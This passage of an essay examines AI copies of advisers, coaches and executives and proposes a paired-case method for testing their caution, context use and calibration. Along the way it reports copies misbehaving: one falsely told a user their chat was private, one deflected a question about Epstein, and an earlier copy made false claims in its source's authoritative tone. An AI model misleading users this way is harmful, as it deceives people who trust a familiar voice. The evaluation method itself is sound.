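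The copy was right to refuse, but Sadki reports only one attempt. A copy that wrote the email half the time would pass a single test half the time. His account also doesn't show whether the refusal came from Watkins's records, Sadki's instructions or the underlying model's general training. Giving the same request to the same model without her records would help to identify the source. Sadki takes the refusal as a sign that builders can develop a copy's honesty separately from its usefulness. If he is right, the refusal is good evidence about his safeguards but poor evidence that the copy had learned Watkins's caution.

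He also protects the copy from gradual change. Praise can't alter it, a correction has to recur in two sessions before it becomes permanent, and he discards any change that lowers a cluster's score on the ten questions. If scores vary much by chance, the last rule will make him discard some improvements and keep some changes that scored well only by luck.

### Copies of coaches and executives

Most commercial copies use material that the person has already published. Delphi, which hosts many of them, tells customers that it captures "not just what you know, but how you think and communicate". Its chief executive, Dara Ladjevardian, made a more testable claim to McCracken (2025) in *Meet Delphi, an AI startup that lets experts turn themselves into chatbots*, saying that the company wants to predict what a person might say in new situations, which would require fidelity in judgement. According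 to Delphi's help page, customers who have their material ready can train a copy in as little as ten minutes, though most people need a few hours. The company keeps uploads in a private index, and answers can link to the original articles and podcasts, which suggests that the copies use retrieval.

| Person copied | Material | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Matthew Hussey, relationship coach | 17 years of content | $39 a month |
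| Tony Robbins, motivational speaker | Decades of talks, books and interviews | $99 a month |
| Gabby Bernstein, spiritual teacher | 20 years of books, talks, workshops and meditations | $199 a year |
| Deepak Chopra, wellness author | 95 books, thousands of videos and decades of talks | $10 a month |

Several of these figures come from a *Wall Street Journal* report of January 2026, which Newser's *AI Puts Tony Robbins at Your Beck and Call* (2026) summarises. According to ITC.ua, a Ukrainian technology site that relays the same report, Hussey's copy has held more than a million conversations and users have spent 1.9 million minutes talking to it by voice, which is less than two minutes per conversation, though many users presumably typed. The newsletter FutureParty reports that the spiritual teacher David Ghiyam's 39,000 followers have exchanged 1.19 million messages with a copy of him,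 or about 30 each. One attraction is the price. According to Gizmodo's *Self-Help Ghouls Are Charging People Absurd Prices to Talk to Impersonator Chatbots*, the copy costs at least $1 a month, while Ghiyam's private coaching costs $15,000 an hour.

Executives use copies inside their companies as well. In The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), Jeremy Allaire, who runs the cryptocurrency company Circle, says he built a copy of himself from podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. He first used it to draft text, then opened it to more than 1,000 employees, who can consult it before bringing something to him. The executive coach Alisa Cohn refers people who can't afford her fee to her copy.

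An author can't know each reader's circumstances, so a book tends to offer general rules. In a private session, the same person applies the rules to one client and sometimes makes an exception. A copy trained on her books may have had no examples of these exceptions, so it could be even less able to tell which client should wait than our adviser's copy, which was trained on recorded sessions.

Heavy use shows that many people want such copies, but not whether the advice matches the real adviser's. Robbins's app averages 4.8 out of 5 from about 2,000 ratings in Apple's store, which reflects the satisfaction of users who chose to rate it. Not everyone wants a copy. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered his for student meetings. "That didn't go very well," he told the newspaper, because the students wanted to meet him.

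### Promises and disclaimers

Sellers present the copies as very close to the person. In *How to Talk About Your Clone* (2024), Ladjevardian advised Delphi's customers to tell their audience that the copy is "not making things up" and shares their truth "just as you would". He recommended against calling it an "AI" or a "bot". The App Store's *Tony Robbins* page invites users to "talk to Tony in real time". A help page from Tony Robbins suggests asking how to approach wealth-building and which habits lead to sustained energy. Good answers to these questions depend on the user's finances and health.

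The company DeepLearning.AI makes far more modest claims in the legal terms for AI Andrew, its copy of the AI researcher Andrew Ng, built from his teachings and public content. DeepLearning.AI's *Terms of Service* (2026) warn that answers may contain errors or fabricated information, are not professional advice and do not reflect Ng's views. Ng doesn't read the conversations, and the company limits its total liability to $100. Ask Ashleigh's *Terms & Conditions* (2025), which cover AI personalities based partly on real people, also state that these personalities don't give professional advice.

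These are different companies from Delphi and Robbins's, so the contrast doesn't prove that one seller makes both statements. Still, users come to a copy like Ng's for his views, but according to its terms, the answers don't reflect them. A general disclaimer also doesn't improve the copy's calibration, because it applies equally to a passage taken from Ng's lectures and to a guess about something he has never discussed.

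### What a few conversations can reveal

Journalists have tried some of these copies and occasionally checked an answer with the real person. In Axios' *Executives love to clone themselves* (2025), a reporter asked Ladjevardian's copy whether Ladjevardian could read their chat. The copy said no and described the chat as totally private. The real Ladjevardian said he could read it and that the copy's answer was probably due to a bug. Delphi's *Digital Identity Protection* (2024) explains that owners can review all conversations or switch on anonymity for users, so the right answer depended on a setting. The copy contradicted Ladjevardian on a fact about the product, not on advice.

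In *How Deepak Chopra’s AI spirituality is hijacking spiritual hunger* (Religion News Service, 2025), Liz Bucar, a professor of religion, describes asking Chopra's AI copy about his contacts with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Instead of answering, it spoke of "external affiliations or misunderstandings" and told her to use her own discernment. Bucar reads this as evasion of responsibility, which seems fair. But she doesn't report asking Chopra the same question, so the exchange doesn't show whether he would have answered differently.

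When McCracken asked about his own health, the copy of the physician Mark Hyman told him to see a healthcare provider. McCracken attributes this to safeguards set by Delphi. Such safeguards protect users, but they are little evidence of how cautious Hyman himself is, since a doctor might refer one patient to a specialist, ask a second for more detail and reassure a third.

Copies can also become out of date. McCracken's copy of himself drew on more than 5,000 articles, podcasts and posts, but many were about obsolete products, and it lacked his view of Apple's upcoming software. He concluded that technology journalism ages too quickly to be good material. Pricing advice has a similar problem, because in a session recorded during a year of high inflation, the adviser may have supported a price rise that they would oppose now.

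Other conversations went better. The copy of the investor Keith Rabois recommended starting a company in Miami rather than San Francisco, and McCracken found it as blunt as the real Rabois. Lennybot, a copy of the business writer Lenny Rachitsky, asked the Straits Times journalist Sarah Kessler who would buy her imaginary peanut brittle. When she said children, it argued that her real customers were their parents. So a commercial copy can ask for a missing fact before giving advice, though one conversation doesn't show how reliably it does.

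These reports can show that a failure or success is possible, but not how common it is. Lennybot has about 100 conversations a day. If one in a hundred went badly wrong, that would be about one a day, but a journalist who had five conversations would have a 95% chance of seeing none. Published cases can also exaggerate the problem, since a striking failure makes a better story than a correct answer. Other failures go unnoticed because the user doesn't know the right answer. The Axios reporter found the error about privacy only by asking the real Ladjevardian. None of these journalists gave a copy and its source the same series of cases and counted how often the two agreed.

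### Does a familiar voice make advice more persuasive?

Sadki thinks two of the false statements, about the missing figure and the unsigned document, did the most damage because the copy made them in the tone Watkins uses for her duties as president. People were ready to believe that tone. His copy only wrote text, and he has decided not to give it her spoken voice or her face. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher quoted in MIT Media Lab's *Some of tech's CEO suite is cloning itself with AI*, raises a similar concern about AI copies in general, saying they can take on the identity of someone people already know and trust, and influence how people think, feel and decide.

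Both are informed opinions, and neither man reports measuring the effect. A researcher could measure it by giving people the same advice, some of it wrong, in the voice of someone they know and in a stranger's voice, then comparing how often they follow the wrong advice. The test would also have to separate the voice from the name, because people may trust anything labelled with their adviser's name, even in plain text. Sales and usage figures don't measure the effect, since someone may enjoy talking to a copy of Robbins without following its advice.

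The effect, if it exists, would probably matter most for people who know the person but not the facts. Sadki could reject the claim about the signature because he knew the document was already signed. If the copy had drafted the email it refused to write, a board member who knew only how Watkins writes would have had no such knowledge to check it against.

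## How to test a copy for caution and use of context

A test of judgement has to give the copy and its source the same cases and compare their answers. Testing caution also requires cases in which the source would ask a question, decline to answer or send the client to someone else.

### A test in five steps

Published studies have used most of these steps separately. The combination is new, and nobody has tried it on a copy of an adviser.

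1. Before building the copy, the builder sets aside whole sessions, including the latest ones. Setting aside single answers would leave the rest of each session in the training data, where it could give the advice away. Kassis has proposed testing on later cases.
2. The adviser answers new cases, and some weeks later answers part of them again without seeing what she said before. The survey studies used such repeats to find their test-retest ceilings.
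3. The copy answers the same cases. So do the model without fine-tuning, the same model with retrieval from her sessions, and a copy of another adviser.
4. A helper marks every reply that asks for facts, declines, refers the client on or qualifies its advice, and then rewrites all the replies, including hers, in neutral prose. Rewriting has precedents, but marking caution beforehand is an addition.
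5. Graders compare the rewritten replies without knowing where each one came from.

The sessions set aside in step 1 show whether the copy predicts advice she really gave. The accounts are missing from those recordings too, so the builder writes them into the new cases to test how the copy uses them.

Each system in step 3 helps rule out a different explanation for a good score. If the untuned model agrees with the adviser as often as the copy does, the copy may have learned only ordinary business sense. If retrieval alone does as well, fine-tuning has added nothing to the decisions. If a copy of another adviser does as well, the agreement has little to do with her. Kassis ran his agent without a file for a similar reason. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* compared participants' written replies with those of their own copy and of a randomly chosen participant's copy. It reports that people's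 wording was slightly closer to their own copy's, but the averages it prints are 0.11 for people's own copies and 0.13 for the others, which suggests the opposite if a higher number means more similar.

### Putting every answer in the same words

Researchers who study AI judges rewrite answers to separate style from content. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) prompted a model to change an answer's style but not its core meaning. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) produced pairs of replies that were identical except for the answer itself. For the adviser, such a pair might be "The client should raise prices now" and "The client should wait before raising prices." Because both replies are in the same plain style, a grader can't reward the copy for phrasing such as "Look".

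Changing the graders' instructions may not be enough. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), AI reviewers scored versions of the same scientific paper written in different styles, and using different reviewing instructions did not change the direction or significance of any effect. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) offers an alternative to rewriting, in which a separate program detects a trait such as wordiness in a text and instructs the judge not to reward it.

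Rewriting can also delete the caution that the test is meant to measure. One of the prompts in *Style Outweighs Substance* tells the model to cut "helpful tips and commentary", and the model could easily cut "send me your accounts first" as one of these. Belem and colleagues found that models often change how certain a sentence sounds without being asked, so the helper marks the cautious replies before rewriting anything.

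Neutral prose does not fix every grading error either. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student math solutions that an AI judge had badly misgraded and put them into a standard format without changing their reasoning. The judge still misgraded 88.9% of them by a wide margin.

### Pairs that differ in one fact

A **paired case** has two versions that differ in one fact. For example, a café owner with healthy margins has eight months of cash in one version and three weeks in the other. If the adviser says "raise" in the first version and "wait" in the second, cash was the deciding fact.

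In a medical example from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the correct starting dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, changes when the patient weighs 100 kg instead of 50 kg. In another question, changing the patient from male to female was plausible but left the answer the same. The model under test wrote these changes. For a copy of the adviser, the builder should write them, and the adviser's own answers should determine which facts mattered.

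She should see the two versions weeks apart and mixed with other cases. Otherwise, she may notice the difference and respond to what she thinks the test is about. The copy should answer each version in a fresh conversation.

A copy that gives the answer "raise" for every client matches her advice on 70 of her hundred old clients when each is tested singly, but pairs expose the weakness because its answer never changes. The other systems in step 3 are still needed. Most advisers would treat three weeks of cash as a reason to wait, so a generic model could pass that pair without having learned anything about her. The most informative pairs differ in a fact that she weighs differently from her colleagues.

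### Forty pairs for the adviser

Suppose the builder writes 40 pairs, and the adviser changes her answer from "raise" to "wait" in 32 of them. When she answers all the cases again, she repeats the change in 28 of those 32. The copy makes the same change in 10 of the 32.

$$\text{raw rate} = \frac{10}{32} = 31\%, \qquad \text{relative to her consistency} = \frac{10/32}{28/32} = \frac{10}{28} = 36\%$$

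The 36% is adjusted in the same way as the normalised accuracy in the survey studies, and the builder should report both figures. The builder should also check which pairs the copy got right. If only 8 of its 10 changes are among the 28 that she repeated, it has matched 29% of her dependable changes.

Chance could produce much of this result. A copy that answers "raise" at random 70% of the time, regardless of the accounts, would switch from "raise" to "wait" in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of pairs, or about 7 of the 32. It would make this switch in 10 or more pairs in about 12% of tests. Running the copy many times on each version would show whether the cash figure changes its advice or the answers differed by chance.

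### Pairs in which the advice should stay the same

In the other 8 pairs the adviser gave the same advice twice, so a copy that changes its advice there is making a mistake. Suppose it goes from "raise" to "wait" in 3 of the 8, or 38%. It would then make this change slightly more often in pairs where she doesn't than in pairs where she does. Its 10 matching changes wouldn't show that it responds to the facts that matter to her, because its advice may be unstable whenever a case changes.

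If the copy changed its answer in none of the 8, the result would be more encouraging, but a copy that changed its answer 31% of the time regardless of the facts would still change none of the 8 in about 5% of tests. The builder should therefore add pairs in which nothing relevant changes, such as the same case in different words.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show how misleading a test can be without such pairs. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. It also changed 14.1% of its answers when they only paraphrased a sentence. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the first alone is not evidence of gender bias. They then applied the same comparison to an earlier study that had reported that medical models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style, and only 5 of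 120 tests remained significant. The method can still detect real effects, since it found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human experts, which is closer to the test a copy needs. Physicians and five older models decided whether patients could look after themselves at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. Some versions of each case changed the patient's gender or made the description more emotional or more hesitant. The researchers selected cases on which the physicians' majority recommendation was the same for both versions. On these cases, the models' accuracy fell by 1.3 to 14.2 percentage points, depending on the model, while the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points. The way the cases were selected partly explains the physicians' stability.

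Gourabathina and colleagues did not include plain paraphrases, so general instability could explain some of the fall. The builder needs to know the cause to decide what to fix, but it makes little difference to the adviser's clients. If she would give the same advice to an anxious and a calm version of the same owner, a copy that tells one to raise prices and the other to wait has given at least one of them advice she would not have given.

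### Four kinds of caution, counted case by case

The builder can measure caution by counting how often each party does four things:

- asks a question before advising
- declines to advise
- refers the client to someone else
- qualifies the advice with a condition or a "probably"

The cases have to give reasons for doing all four. Some should leave out the accounts, and someone should have these ready and reveal only what the adviser or the copy asks for. Others might mention a lawsuit with the landlord, which the adviser would leave to a lawyer, or include a request she would refuse.

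It isn't enough for the copy to ask questions as often as she does. Suppose there are 50 cases, and the adviser asks a question first in 20 of them. Two copies also ask in 20:

| | Asks in total | In the 20 cases where she asks | In the 30 where she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Copy B | 20 | 16 | 4 |

Both match her overall rate of 40%. But copy A asks in 40% of the cases where she asks and in 40% of those where she doesn't, exactly as if it chose at random. **Cohen's kappa** measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

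$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Copy A agrees with the adviser in 26 cases (both ask in 8 and neither asks in 18), or 52%. Chance agreement is also 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52%, so Copy A's kappa is zero. Copy B agrees with her in 42 cases, or 84%, and its kappa is 0.67.

The builder should make the same comparison for declining, referring on and qualifying. For qualifying, it also helps to count uncertainty laundering and directive loss separately. The adviser's second round of answers is useful too, because she may ask for the accounts one day and not another.

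A copy can also ask at the right time but about the wrong thing. If the client has no accounts and the copy asks what colour the shop is, it has asked before advising, but not what the adviser would have asked. *When and What to Ask* (2026) handles this with a list of points that a model must resolve before its final answer. The adviser could write such a list for each case, and the builder could check how many items the copy asked about.

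### Do models ask when something is missing?

Before anyone trains a copy, benchmarks of ordinary models suggest how cautious it will be. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) took real requests to a commercial AI assistant and removed information from them in stages, so that "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" ended up as "Help me work on this article". A simulated user knew the full request and revealed each missing piece only if the model asked about it.

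Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked a question first in less than 11% of the incomplete requests. Zhang and colleagues then tried to make one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, ask more. The table shows the percentage of requests in which it asked:

| Version of the model | Complete requests | Goal unclear | Goal and details unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Told to ask | 42.8 | 38.4 | 47.2 |
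| Trained to ask | 5.2 | 88.4 | 91.2 |

Telling the model to ask for missing information made it ask about as often when requests were complete as when they were incomplete. It behaved like copy A, and would have seemed much improved to a builder who tested only incomplete requests. Training taught it to distinguish the two kinds of request much better, but the gain carried over only partly to a different set of ambiguous questions, where the trained model asked for clarification 16.3% of the time, up from 1.1%.

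These figures don't show how often a model should ask for clarification. Zhang and colleagues counted a question as the correct response to every incomplete request, although a person might reasonably guess what some of them meant. A test of a copy uses the adviser's own behaviour as the standard instead. The simulated user in Zhang and colleagues' test was also more cooperative than many clients, who may not know their margins or may not want to disclose them.

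Models sometimes seem to notice that information is missing and still not ask for it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise an ambiguous question when asked to classify it, but rarely ask for clarification when they just have to respond. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that models that reason before answering internally registered that a problem had no solution but didn't say so. According to *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025), such models asked for missing information only about half the time even when explicitly prompted to, though their questions were usually relevant.

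*Knowing but Not Showing* reports that adding retrieved text made models less likely to ask for clarification, whether or not the question was ambiguous. A copy that retrieves ten old sessions about bakeries might therefore be less likely to request this baker's accounts, even though the old sessions contain nothing about them. The builder can check this by running the cases with retrieval on and off.

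*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used 20 datasets to test whether 20 models would decline to answer questions that had no known answer, lacked necessary facts or rested on a false premise. Training models to reason made them worse at declining by 24% on average, and larger models did little better than small ones. A carefully written instruction helped. Those models are more than a year old, so newer ones may do better. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) used answerable and unanswerable questions of similar difficulty, so that a model could not score well by declining whenever a question looked hard. A test of the adviser's copy needs the same balance, because otherwise a copy that refused every client with a difficult question could appear careful.

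### Using what a client said months ago

Context can also come from earlier conversations. A client may have told the adviser in March that a competitor was closing, and in September she has to remember this and recognise that it now matters. Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RealCompanion*, built a benchmark for this kind of memory from ten people's real conversations with an AI companion, 27,218 messages over as much as 120 days. It tests how well a system understands the user, not how well it copies anybody, and the conversations are not advisory sessions. But it scores three decisions that a copy also has to make:

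- **Restraint** is leaving the past alone when the current message doesn't need it.
- **Retrieval** is finding the earlier messages that matter.
- **Application** is using them in the reply.

In a random sample, only 3.4% of the users' messages depended on anything outside the current thread. When one did, the furthest message it needed was typically 2,157 messages back. An average score for retrieval is therefore very misleading. A method that takes the five latest messages included a needed one in 95.9% of all cases, but in only 2.2% of those that depended on something distant. Keyword search included one in 24.8% of the distant cases.

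Behnam and colleagues measured restraint with 120 messages that could be answered without information from the past. Gemini 3 Flash never brought up the past when it had no earlier messages to read, but it did so in 60.8% of its replies when given ten from a keyword search. It still did so in 29.2% when given only messages chosen as relevant to the conversation.

Part of this came from the heading given to the ten search results. Calling them "retrieved memories" instead of "earlier messages from this chat" raised the model's use of the past by 10 to 14 percentage points. The increase was similar whether or not the reply needed anything from the past, so the heading made the model less restrained but no better at judging when the past was needed. Labelling old passages "relevant sessions" could have the same effect on the adviser's copy, which might then bring up another client's second oven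 when advising a florist.

Behnam and colleagues also had three AI systems read each person's full history and describe the person. The systems recovered 86% to 89% of the entries in the benchmark's own description, but only 56% to 59% of what they wrote was in it. The researchers conclude that the systems imagined the rest, but some of the extra entries could be true. A model also drafted the benchmark's description, which left out more when a history was long, and the three systems agreed with one another more than with that description. The adviser can settle such doubts about a persona file by reading the entries herself.

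For her copy, the builder could mark which earlier facts each of her replies depends on, then score the three decisions separately. Sadki's copy of Watkins, for example, failed at retrieval when it didn't open the meeting records, so more instructions about how to use them would not have helped.

### Sounding sure and being right

The **Brier score** measures how well stated confidence fits the results. For each piece of advice, one takes the confidence $c$ as a number between 0 and 1, and sets $o$ to 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score is the average squared difference:

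$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

A perfect score is zero. Suppose the adviser's copy says "raise them" firmly to everyone, a reader takes this as 95% confidence, and the advice is right for 70% of clients. Its score is

$$0.7 \times (0.95 - 1)^2 + 0.3 \times (0.95 - 0)^2 \approx 0.27$$

If it gave the same advice but said that it was 70% sure, the score would be

$$0.7 \times (0.7 - 1)^2 + 0.3 \times (0.7 - 0)^2 = 0.21$$

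The advice is no better, but the client now knows roughly how far to trust it. To do better than 0.21, the copy has to tell clients apart. In the earlier example, 25 clients mentioned paying a supplier late, and 20 of them were short of cash. Of the other 75 clients, 65 had sound accounts. A copy that told the 25 to wait with 80% confidence and the 75 to raise prices with 87% confidence would score 0.13.

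Matching the adviser's confidence is a different goal from matching the copy's own accuracy. Suppose she sounds 95% sure and, because she has read the accounts, is right 95% of the time. Her Brier score is about 0.05. The firm copy matches her confidence but scores 0.27, while the copy that says 70% sounds much less sure than she does and serves the client better. The builder should report both how far the copy's confidence is from hers and how well it fits the copy's own results, because a single number for "calibration like the adviser's" would mix the two.

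Both measures need a number for how sure a sentence sounds. The 95% for "raise them" is an assumption, which a builder could replace by asking several clients how confident each reply sounds. The clients should read the original wording, because a version rewritten in neutral prose may sound less firm.

It is harder to establish whether the advice was right. If a client raises prices and her business survives, nobody knows what would have happened if she had waited. The adviser and the copy could instead make predictions that somebody can check later, such as whether the client will still have a month of cash at the end of the year. The builder can also count the copy's advice as right when it agrees with the adviser's. The Brier score then shows how well the copy's confidence matches how often it agrees with the adviser, but not whether clients would benefit from following its advice.

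### Can an AI judge do the grading?

A test with several systems, many cases and repeated runs produces thousands of replies, so a builder will want an AI judge to mark them. How much the builder can trust the judge depends on what it has to decide.

AI judges seem fairly good at rating broad, visible traits. In *PERSONA* (2026), two AI judges' ratings of how strongly a reply expressed a personality trait correlated at about 0.91 with the average of three experts' ratings. *From Facts to Insights* (2026) reports correlations of 0.82 and 0.84 between an AI judge's ratings of role-play and those of two human raters, whose ratings correlated with each other at 0.88. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), an AI judge scored role-play dialogues from 1 to 5, matching one human rater's score exactly 64% of the time and coming within one point 94% of the time. That rater was one of the researchers, and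 one point can be a big difference on a five-point scale.

Judges are less reliable on fine distinctions. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, asked judges to score how well replies fitted descriptions such as "high agreeableness". GPT-5.4 scored the correct pairing above one with the opposite trait in 97.0% of tests, but above both of two near misses involving other traits in only 44.6%. Ties counted as failures, which explains part of the drop, since ties are common on a five-point scale. With half credit for ties, GPT-5.4 preferred the correct pairing in about 79% of comparisons. Changing the scale from five to seven points also shifted the results. Two advisers with similar training are more like near misses than opposites, and real people are harder to describe than a single trait.

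Model judges may not recognise who is speaking. *PersonaEval* (2025) tested them on dialogues from novels, scripts and videos. The best model identified the speaker about 69% of the time, compared with 90.8% for human participants.

AI judges agree with human raters more on some traits related to caution than on others. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and AI ratings of 300 single replies and found a correlation of 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference. Agreement improved when the researchers averaged many replies from each model, but averaging doesn't help when comparing a copy with its source case by case, because each reply then needs a reliable rating. Judges may also penalise caution itself. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that most of the judges it tested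 marked answers down for expressing uncertainty, even though the wording didn't affect whether the answer was correct.

AI judges are more reliable on narrow questions. Behnam and colleagues had a person check their judge on 500 replies. The two agreed 90.6% of the time on whether a reply brought up the past (kappa 0.80), but kappa was only 0.55 on how well a reply matched the content of a reference answer. A builder should therefore ask an AI judge "Does this reply request the accounts before giving advice?" rather than "Is this as cautious as she would be?" The builder can then compare the copy with the adviser by counting how often each does so. Someone should still check a sample of the judge's marks by hand, and the adviser is the best person to check those that depend on what she meant.
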